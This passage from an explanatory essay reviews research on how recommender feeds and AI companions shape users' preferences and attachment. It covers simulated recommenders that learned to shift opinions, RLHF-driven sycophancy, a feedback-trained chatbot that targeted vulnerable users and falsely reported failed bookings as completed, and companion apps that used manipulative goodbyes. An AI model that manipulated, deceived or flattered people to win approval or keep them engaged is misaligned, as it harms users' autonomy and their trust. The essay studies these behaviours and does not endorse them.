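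Readers rated the algorithm's tweets as expressing more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They also rated them as more partisan and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24. Readers felt angrier themselves, by 0.27, and thought worse of their opponents after reading, by 0.17, but they also felt slightly happier. The researchers found a similar pattern when they had GPT-4, rather than the readers, rate the tweets' content.

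They then asked whether participants wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, people preferred the algorithm's choices to the chronological ones, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Kleinberg and colleagues' model would predict this kind of gap between what people do and what they say they want, though 0.18 is a modest difference.

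In earlier studies of angry posts, it was often unclear whether the ranking or the users' own choice of accounts was responsible. Comparison with a chronological feed helps because the accounts someone chose to follow can't explain the whole difference between the two feeds. It doesn't fully separate the two causes, since people often follow accounts that the algorithm showed them first.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by what the person said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan. But this was almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. People who dislike angry politics, it seems, mostly dislike it when it is aimed at them. (The researchers only had twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked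 by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions might do better.)

Economists often trust behaviour more than stated preferences, because people may give survey answers that sound respectable. Someone who enjoyed a political quarrel might still say they didn't want to see it. Rating twenty tweets in a row is also very different from scrolling, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The study was a snapshot, so it can't show whether the feelings last or change anyone's politics. X also no longer runs the algorithm the study tested.

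Newer data broadly support this. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected feeds from 715 American users in September and October 2024, before X's change to Grok. They used a language model to label the basic values that posts expressed, such as caring or tradition, and compared these with users' stated values using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the values that the algorithm promoted among those posts were slightly opposed to users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study Republicans had a tiny positive match.

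Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People's likes and reposts fitted their stated values, while their replies fitted much less well and, for Democrats, ran slightly against them. If people reply in order to argue, and the formula weights replies heavily, the system will keep showing them things to argue with, which is the same pattern as in the chisel example. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and few of those were replies. Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test.

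### The platforms' reply

Companies don't rank by raw engagement alone. They also survey users about individual posts, offer buttons such as "show less", and test whether a change keeps people coming back over the long run. In a workshop summarised by Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms train models to predict survey answers and use those predictions in ranking. They also agreed that this can improve retention, the share of users who keep returning. If they are right, a company can ask people what they want without losing its audience. But expert consensus is weaker evidence than published experiments, and Milli and colleagues consider the current use of such signals minimal. People click far more often than they answer surveys, so platforms have much more engagement data than any other kind.

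X's code fits that description fairly well. It has a place for an occasional survey at slot 12 of the feed, but the fifteen predicted actions X listed in May don't include a survey answer. The penalty for a predicted "not interested" is substantial. The Knight Institute welcomed a similar penalty in 2023 because it let users improve their feeds by spending a little time saying what they didn't want. Since August, X has raised its penalty by 29% and the weight on likes by 42%, so the penalty has shrunk relative to likes.

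Retention is a better target than the length of a visit because the decision to open an app is more likely to be deliberate. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self makes that decision, but it chooses to return as long as a visit is worth anything at all. With the numbers above, a user who gains 1 unit from a visit returns just as reliably as one who gains 19. A company that tracked only retention would therefore not detect a problem with Sam's evenings until about the time he deleted the app.

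## Can a recommender system change what its users want?

A ranking system that predicts Sam's next click treats his tastes as fixed. If he likes restored tools, it shows him more of them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who writes on the risks of AI, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a better way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". (A sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the passage.) Someone with strong, narrow tastes is easier to please than someone with mild, varied ones. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), Russell added that hundreds of small nudges a day could change a person a great deal.

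This kind of preference shift would be harder to spot than a feed that only keeps Sam up late. If he watches until midnight when he had planned to stop earlier, he can complain about it. If the feed also changed his plans, he might have no complaint and would report in a survey that he was satisfied.

### Looking one click ahead, or many

An ordinary ranker learns to predict what a user will do with the next item, and its training scores each prediction separately. Reinforcement learning is a different method. The system tries out sequences of actions and learns which ones bring the largest total reward:

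total reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward from the first recommendation, such as 1 for a click, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A next-click ranker in effect has γ = 0. Later changes in Sam's tastes can't affect its score, so its training gives it no direct incentive to cause them. With γ close to 1, next month's clicks count too, and they depend on what Sam will like next month, which may depend on what he sees today. Changing his tastes then becomes one way to raise the total. The software can do this without a concept of taste, because it only has to learn that some sequences of videos bring more reward than others.

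A hypothetical example shows how changing a user's tastes could increase clicks. Sam clicks on 30 of every 100 videos about tool restoration and 25 of every 100 about celebrity feuds. Restoration videos don't change his tastes, but feuds have running plots, and after a month of feud videos he would click on 60 of every 100. The app shows him 100 videos a month for two months.

serve his present tastes: 30 + 30 = 60 clicks

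cultivate the feuds: 25 + 60 = 85 clicks

A next-click ranker picks restoration both times because 30 clicks is more than 25, so it misses the 60 clicks the alternative would have brought in the second month. A system trained on total clicks gives up 5 in the first month to gain 30 in the second. It would do the same even if it discounted the second month heavily, as long as the discount factor γ was above one-sixth.

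A system that plans further ahead can gain from smaller changes in taste. If a month of feuds raised Sam's clicking only to 32 in 100, cultivating his taste for them would produce fewer clicks over two months (57 rather than 60) but more over four (121 rather than 120). In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that if a system can permanently move someone to a taste that earns more on average, the best strategy over a long enough period is always to do so.

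The example assumes that Sam comes to like feuds more as he sees more of them. If he got bored of them, there would be nothing to gain from showing them to him. The example also leaves open whether the month of feuds created a taste or revealed one he already had, since his clicks would be the same either way.

Short-sighted systems can do harm. A ranker that considers only the next click will keep serving clickbait, even though clickbait makes people trust the feed less. A longer horizon helps because lost trust eventually reduces clicks. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They also point out that it can be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. For instance, a company might test several next-click rankers for weeks and keep whichever one retains the most users. It would then be selecting for long-run engagement, though it trained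 none of the rankers for that.

### What the simulated systems learned

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use the term "user tampering" for the behaviour Russell described. By their definition, tampering is learnable if the system can raise its reward by influencing the user's opinions. The system exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect opinions.

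To test whether a standard algorithm would exploit it, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation. A recommender made 30 suggestions to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. They also built in a rule that articles from the opposing side make users more partisan, loosely based on experiments with real people.

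The algorithm learned a three-stage strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's political leaning. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on but which made them more left-wing. It then showed them left-wing articles for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but did not try to shift centrists because no articles could change their views in this simulation.

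The strategy did only about as well as a crude recommender that chose sources at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training still led to tampering every time they repeated it. The small difference in performance also suggests that a company could give up tampering without losing much, at least in a setting like this one.

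*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes how a company could check whether a new algorithm would shift users' tastes before releasing it. The method trains a model on records of what past users saw and chose, then uses it to simulate how tastes would develop under the new recommender. The company still has to decide which changes are worrying. For this, the researchers treated large departures from two "safe" reference points as suspect, without trying to define bad shifts. One was the tastes the user started with. The other was the tastes the user would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random, as a stand-in for having no recommender.

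They tested this on simulated users, whose enjoyment of the recommended items they could score by any of these tastes:

| Recommender | By the user's tastes at the time | By their original tastes | By their tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-click | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

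The reinforcement learning system scored highest when judged by the preferences its users ended up with, but lowest when judged by those they started with. Adding the penalty reversed this, though the system then got slightly less engagement than even the next-click system. A penalised system trained only on the learned model, without access to the simulated users' true psychology, did almost as well.

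Neither reference point is a good guide to what is best for anyone. Judging by people's original tastes would count learning to love opera as harm, and a random feed isn't much like life without a feed. Carroll and colleagues intended both as cautious defaults. They also say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will be like that. The two simulations therefore show that common training methods can find a way to score better by changing people if one exists, but not whether one exists on a real platform.

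### Loops that nobody planned

A feed might also change tastes without any incentive to do so. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interest in an item rises a little after each click and falls a little each time they see it and don't click. The recommender shows more of what gets clicks, which strengthens the interest and brings more clicks. The paper calls the result degenerate if interest drifts without limit from where it began. It proves that, under fairly mild conditions, this happens to any item the system never stops showing.

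In their simulation, five recommenders each chose 5 items out of 100 in each of 5,000 rounds. Four quickly narrowed both the feed and the user's interests to a handful of items. The fastest was the one that maximised long-run engagement, which agrees with Russell's argument, but the second fastest simply served the user's current interests. Even random recommendations caused some drift, though very slowly. The best remedies were to keep trying items at random and to keep adding new ones, at a rate at least proportional to the number of items shown.

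This model also builds in its main assumption, that clicking on something makes people like it more. Repetition can also have the opposite effect, as when people tire of a favourite song. *SimUSER* (2025) provides slight support for the assumption. Its 50 simulated film viewers, played by language models, were recommended only action and horror films and came to rate those genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people are supposed to behave, which the simulated viewers may simply be reproducing, and the researchers call for more validation.

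### Which version of the person should the system serve?

Even a company that sincerely wants to give users what they want has an incomplete goal if those wants can change, as Carroll and colleagues show in the 2024 paper. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. The first conspiracy video lowers his satisfaction by 100 points but turns him into a believer, and each later one raises it by 100. After three videos he is 100 points ahead. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such videos, even if he became a believer, but once he believes, he would want it always to show them, even if he later stopped believing.

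They compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It pays to convert Bob |
| The person at the end | It pays even more, because Bob's first reaction no longer counts |
| The person at the start | Nobody gets to change their mind |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help anyone improve on that |
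| The person at each moment, provided the system leaves their tastes to develop as they would have without it | Often it may do nothing at all |
| The person now, ignoring all later effects | Clickbait |
| One version, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose |
| Every version, each of whom must be at least as well off as if the system did nothing | Often it may do nothing at all |

Following what a user originally wanted can also go wrong. Derek, for example, wants to be a poet, but the life would make him miserable. A system that acted on his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there long after he had come to hate it.

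The arithmetic can't show which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers would fit a story in which the influence looks welcome, such as one where Bob hates exercise until somebody gets him running. Russell made a similar point in the World Economic Forum interview: reading the Financial Times changes people's preferences too, and nobody wants to remain a newborn baby. John Christman's historical test of autonomy, whether a person would accept how they came to have a desire, helps somewhat with Derek. It helps less with Bob, because the Bob who has become a believer would probably say that the videos showed him the truth.

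Carroll and colleagues doubt that any rule will prove correct, but they aren't pessimistic. Even without a theory, people manage to help friends and children whose wishes change, usually in ways that everyone finds acceptable.

### Is this happening on real platforms?

Russell said in the same interview that the argument relies on mathematical models because the platforms don't share the relevant data. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way, but it is doubtful that current ones do. The post's reasoning is that changing people is hard, so any gain to a platform would probably be tiny compared with random noise and with the gains from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguishes new information from new preferences. If YouTube introduces Sam to a channel about Japanese saws, he will click on more saw videos,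 but his preferences may not have changed.

The incentive to change what users want is strongest in systems that plan over long periods. These seem to be uncommon, though companies are working on them. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Pinterest engineers, reports that large recommenders commonly prioritise immediate feedback and that few use reinforcement learning. In the paper's live test on a video platform, reinforcement learning raised the number of videos that people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. But the system planned only to the end of a single session, which leaves little time to change what a user wants.

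*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a longer test, which the Chinese video company Kuaishou ran for two months on a fifth of its short-video feed's users. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, which counts as a large gain at Kuaishou's size. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports gains from training Pinterest's home feed on what users do later. These tests tracked engagement, so they can't show whether anybody's tastes changed, but a rise in watch time of about a tenth of a percent doesn't suggest a powerful new way to change what people want.

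The most striking field evidence comes from a campaign that increased the late-night use it was meant to reduce. In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users asked 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers to go to bed. For a week, it slightly boosted these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, stopping for each user once they had received one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

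They think the system had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to learn that those users liked them. The campaign provided that information, and the system adjusted their feeds. The data, including a shift in later feeds towards related videos, fit the idea that these users already liked celebrities, but they would look much the same if the clips had given people a new taste for them. The effect is also surprisingly large, given that only 18% of the boosted group saw a reminder, against 2% of the others, so it would be good to repeat the experiment. Either way, a brief change to the ranking had lasting effects on what people watched that no part of the system had planned.

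### Narrower feeds, and who narrows them

If feeds were steadily shrinking people's interests, their viewing should become less varied over time. Audits with automated accounts find that feeds narrow. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) found that the app strongly amplified topics matching a bot's assigned interests within about 200 videos, or an hour and a half of browsing, though it never showed those topics exclusively. *PersonaAct* (2026) used software agents modelled on real viewers and found that the videos became less varied with continued use on Bilibili, Douyin and Kuaishou. How easily an agent could escape its bubble depended on the platform and the agent's own habits. One agent scored 0.27 for ease of escape on Bilibili and 0.11 on Douyin.

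These audits measure what the app offers. A bot that acts out a fixed interest in gaming can't become more interested in it, so it can't show whether the app changes what users want.

Data from real users are less clear-cut. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), an analysis of TikTok users' viewing, found narrow "micro-bubbles" within a session but varied content over longer periods. As time went on, the app recommended less popular videos and people spent longer watching. The recommendations may have come to match users' existing tastes better, or they may have changed those tastes. For recommenders more generally, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes the evidence on variety as conflicting. Recommendations can lead each person to explore more widely while total demand concentrates on fewer items, because people discover the same new things.

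Users also do some of the narrowing themselves. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, which found that people's own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that whether a user's interests become extreme depends on the user's own psychology, and that a recommender can only speed this up or slow it down. But if last month's feed influenced this month's choices, a study that attributes those choices to the user will understate the feed's effect.

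A platform could investigate this directly by giving some users a long-horizon recommender and others a next-click one for several months, then showing both groups the same random selection of videos. Since the feeds would now be identical, any difference in what the groups chose would have to come from the users. That difference might still reflect existing tastes that one recommender had uncovered and the other had missed. Platforms routinely run controlled experiments on their recommenders but give outside researchers only restricted access to the results, according to *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 144 studies.

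## How do AI companions build attachment?

A feed can only show what somebody has already posted, whereas an AI companion writes every reply for one person and can always address exactly what is on that person's mind. It also has better information. Sam's app had to infer from his pauses that he liked old tools, but the woman in the opening example, who had quarrelled with her sister, told her companion what her sister said and why it hurt.

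Many companion apps also store details from earlier chats. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) describes three features that make such a chatbot feel like company: its replies fit what the user has just said, it draws on a shared past, and it comes across as somebody in particular. A feed also keeps a record of its users, but few people feel they share memories with it. Knowing that a companion is software doesn't seem to protect people much. Users who knew this well still described guilt, obligation and grief.

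### How one confidence leads to the next

Attachment seems to grow through a loop. The user confides something, and the software replies warmly, referring to the details. The user feels understood and confides more, which gives the software more material for the next reply.

The first step may be easier than it would be with a friend, because people feel less exposed to judgement. Namvarpour and colleagues note that this feeling is unrelated to how private the data really are. At the second step, the user's mood affects the reply. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that chatbots become more sycophantic when a message has emotional content, so the woman would probably get more agreement while upset than once she had calmed down. Citing earlier research, it adds that people who feel understood are more likely to keep talking, disclose more and eventually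 defer to the chatbot.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with chatbots between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman had told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating was a smart way to protect herself, and she came to trust it more and ask for its judgement more often. When it brought up small details from days before, she felt it really cared about her.

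Companions also keep conversations going by asking questions. When one man said that his companion's words had cheered him up, it asked him to describe the better feeling. *PaRT* (2025) describes a social chatbot that raises new topics itself instead of waiting for the user. In a week-long test, this lengthened the average conversation from 297 to 362 seconds. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), Yun, Taranova and Wang had 22 adults chat for a month with a companion that had a hidden goal for each conversation. Its persistent questions about feelings sometimes made participants feel pushed, but they also set limits, and control of the conversation shifted from turn to turn.

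*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. This is a correlation, and people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn it romantic.

People can quickly form relationships with ordinary chatbots without meaning to. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, reports that many users turn to such chatbots for emotional support within days. Because chats are private, the Carnegie Mellon researchers are using court documents to learn how these relationships develop, and those documents cover the cases that went badly.

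### Why the replies are so agreeable

After training a language model on a vast amount of text, developers usually tune it on human judgements. They show raters two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of reply that raters prefer, and train the chatbot to score well. The raters see only a short exchange, so they never find out what happened afterwards, such as whether a user who asked about a quarrel with her sister made up with her.

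Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how this process can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the idealised training they analyse, the chance of each reply changes like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β measures how strongly training favours high-scoring replies. Suppose that before tuning, the companion tells the woman half the time that her sister was wrong and half the time that both of them had a point. Raters prefer the first reply 60% of the time. In the standard scoring model, the two scores differ by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41, so after tuning the odds that the companion takes her side are 1.5 to the power of β.

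| Strength of training (β) | How often the companion takes her side |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

The raters in this example were fairly evenly split, yet strong training produces a companion that almost always agrees. A slight preference for candour would have made it candid instead. The effect fades when one response is already nearly certain. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement higher, and that this changed the chatbots' behaviour in every set-up they tried. They studied agreement with false beliefs, but their theorem applies to any behaviour that earns higher scores.

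A friend can be kind and still say that the other person in a quarrel had a point. *Position* (2026), which calls for chatbots that serve people's long-term well-being, argues that models learn to treat sympathy and endorsement as the same thing if raters reward affirmation. Experiments suggest that the two are hard to separate. According to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), tuning models for warmth raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

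### When users supply the ratings

Companies can also train chatbots on users' own reactions, such as a thumbs-up, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used other language models to play the users of a small chatbot that had already had safety training. In repeated rounds, they trained the chatbot to produce more of what these simulated users liked and less of what they disliked.

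Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and violence in therapy-style chats with users who wanted encouragement. As a booking assistant, it told users that failed bookings had gone through, because users couldn't see the error. It also agreed with extreme political views and played down the dangers of harmful actions users were considering.

In these first runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the therapy chats with only 2% of users responding that way. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in that 2% and to give everyone else sensible advice, because this combination won the most approval. The result held even when the susceptible users were not described as gullible.

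This chatbot scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before the training. Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful therapy advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings, but the booking assistant then stopped lying and began to talk people out of booking instead.

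No real users took part, and the researchers chose situations in which what users approve of conflicts with what benefits them. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn during training to identify susceptible people whose messages reveal it, but not that any company's chatbot has done so.

Later evidence from real products supports the milder part of the finding. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, which then began to flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The company started withdrawing the update three days later (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). One cause it gave was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which together with other changes had weakened the main reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025).

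Engineers at Meta ran into a similar problem with the social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them good night. A system that maximised thumbs-up would therefore learn to flatter. The engineers did not train on such signals directly and used them only to help select training examples.

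### What happens when someone says goodbye

People leave a feed by closing it, but some say goodbye to a chatbot first. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found goodbyes in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of chat data. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and appeared in more than half of the longest ones. An app can therefore often detect when someone is about to leave, and can respond.

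"Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's last reply was emotionally manipulative. They judged it manipulative in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies.

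The most common kind of manipulative reply, about a third of the total, suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Hosts say this to departing guests without manipulating them, so 37.4% may be too high an estimate of manipulation. Other replies are harder to excuse, such as those in which the companion claimed to exist only for the user or described grabbing the user's arm.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Jessie's answer varied at random, and participants could stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the answers and rated how likely they would be to give up the app because of it.

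| Answer to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| The companion needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |
| The user owes it an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |

All five manipulative answers kept people longer than the neutral one. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reported that engagement rose up to 14-fold, but from almost nothing. Even the most effective answer added less than a minute and a half. It worked by arousing curiosity, and people were no more likely to want to quit afterwards, so a company would have little reason to drop it. The needy and forceful answers also got people to write back by making them angry.

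Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. Three-quarters of those who wrote again repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of chatting as after fifteen. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a later summary of the research, reports that curiosity was less effective at keeping people chatting when they perceived an intention to manipulate them.

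Someone who decides to leave but keeps chatting out of politeness or irritation seems to be making Noggle's second kind of mistake, a choice against their own better judgement. But these participants hadn't decided to leave, because the researchers told them to say goodbye. A short chat with an unfamiliar chatbot also can't show how hard it is for people to leave a companion they have used for a year.

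### People who tried to leave

Six of the 16 relationships in Chen and Hiniker's study had ended. One woman planned to delete her companion after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. A man who wanted to leave an app called Kindroid went back because the characters' moving faces seemed so alive. Another woman's companion threatened suicide when she tried to break up with it, which left her afraid to try an AI relationship again. A user had based that character on someone with a mental illness in a book, so the threat may have come more from the role than from the company's design.

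The companions didn't always discourage users from having a life outside the relationship. When one participant said she wanted to go out and meet people, her companion agreed that she should, then added that she would always have it until then. The study included only 16 people, some of whom the researchers approached because they had posted about their relationships online, so it can describe such experiences but can't show how common they are.

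Namvarpour and colleagues studied teenagers through Reddit posts instead of interviews, analysing 3,930 posts that software had classified as probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. The writers described comfort and practice for difficult conversations, but also dependence, trouble at school and companions that replaced friends. Some were distressed when an update changed a companion or the service went down. The researchers had searched for words about attachment, distress and overuse, so the posts are weak evidence about teenagers in general.

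### Who benefits from attachment?

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and longer use can increase revenue from all three. Some companies have openly trained their chatbots to encourage longer use. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for Chai that generated several possible replies and sent the one users seemed most likely to find engaging. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and the share of users who kept coming back rose by more than 30%. At Meta, seven of the eight chatbot versions released between 2024 and 2025 increased engagement in week-long tests, with gains of up to 19.4% in how much people used them. Over the project, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%.

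But the incentive doesn't predict an app's behaviour well. Chai carries advertisements and had trained its chatbots for longer conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that produced any. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether such replies come from training, from developers' instructions or are unplanned. A subscription business also needs customers to renew, which gives it a reason to avoid the needy replies that made people want to quit.

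The features that build attachment are also much of what makes companions useful. Companions are available at night, when friends are usually asleep, and they remember earlier conversations, so users don't have to explain the same family quarrel each time. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who felt that his family didn't understand his autism, thought his companion was well worth $40. Another felt less lonely while travelling after her companion recommended a restaurant, though she knew it had made up its claim to have eaten there. De Freitas and colleagues' earlier research found that companions can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard.

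Flourish suggests that a companion can be supportive without pressing people to stay when they try to leave. Excessive agreement may be harder to remove. Asking the woman how her sister might describe the quarrel could comfort her just as much and be more useful. But if raters prefer the more agreeable reply 60% of the time, training will make that question rare.

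## How can a loss of autonomy be measured?

Researchers have no agreed way to measure the autonomy of people who use AI. Bengio and colleagues blame this partly on the lack of a shared definition and partly on practical obstacles, since independent researchers can seldom see how people use chatbots and few studies have followed users for long. Definitions were also rare in earlier research. *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (2023), a review of 161 papers on human-computer interaction from 1990 to 2022, found that few defined autonomy or agency.

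In practice, researchers measure proxies for autonomy, such as loneliness, hours of use or how readily a chatbot makes decisions for people. A product can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For instance, an AI companion might make a user less lonely while gradually taking over her decisions.

### Asking people

The most direct method is to ask people how much control they feel they have. In *SHRIMP* (2026), a study of robots that plan tasks, participants rated statements such as "The system let me do things my own way" from 1 to 5. Sam would probably give his video app a low rating at midnight, but someone whose wishes the app had changed might give it a 5.

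Psychologists also test the sense of agency indirectly by asking people to estimate the time between their action and its result. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) cites doubts about whether such tests predict what happens to users. It is also hard to see how estimates of a brief delay could show whether people live by their own values.

Studies of companions usually measure harm instead. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT users weekly questionnaires on loneliness, contact with friends and family, emotional dependence and problematic use. They measured emotional dependence with the "craving" part of a scale about human relationships, reworded to refer to a chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a report from the same project, includes impaired autonomy in its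 definition of emotional dependence. But the craving questions cover only distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, so they don't measure impaired autonomy.

Most people also score near the bottom of these scales. After a week, Fang and colleagues' participants averaged 1.45 for emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5. A small rise in the average could come from a few people with serious problems.

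Some newer scales include items about decisions, such as "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions" in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026). Others still focus on feelings. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes the statement that the AI plays an indispensable role in the person's emotional life. Reversed statements, such as one about not needing any emotional support from the AI, help to catch people who agree with everything.

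A scale can also miss people who say they have the problem. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani et al., 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who considered themselves dependent disagreed, on average, with the statements in existing dependence scales. Their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was 1 out of 5, the same as everyone else's. They mostly used "dependent" to mean that they turned to a chatbot many times a day and let it do their learning or deciding. One felt a need to consult a chatbot before making any decision.

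Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so the emotional scales may have correctly found little emotional dependence. But a study that used only those scales would have missed what these people were worried about. They also used chatbots more often than the others did, but their sessions weren't significantly longer, so a warning based on session length might miss them too.

Other scales mix dependence with enthusiasm. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* measured the intensity of Character.AI use with seven questions, including how long people chatted each day and whether they were proud to tell others about it. The average answer to "I would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available" was 5 out of 7, but people can be sorry to lose something they value, such as a local library, without being dependent on it.

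### Hours, intentions and regrets

People are bad at estimating how much time they spend on social media, although time seems easier to measure than autonomy. The 319 students in *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* reported 146 minutes a day, while their phones logged 102. Women overestimated by 58 minutes on average and men by 22, so the difference between the sexes was 59 minutes in the self-reports but 23 in the logs.

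Other studies also find large errors. In *Likes and impulsivity*, 12% of participants placed their screen time in the right range, and 71% overestimated it. People may recall short periods more accurately. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, 495 adolescents estimated their screen time about right on average for the three weeks that an app had tracked them, but not for the past year.

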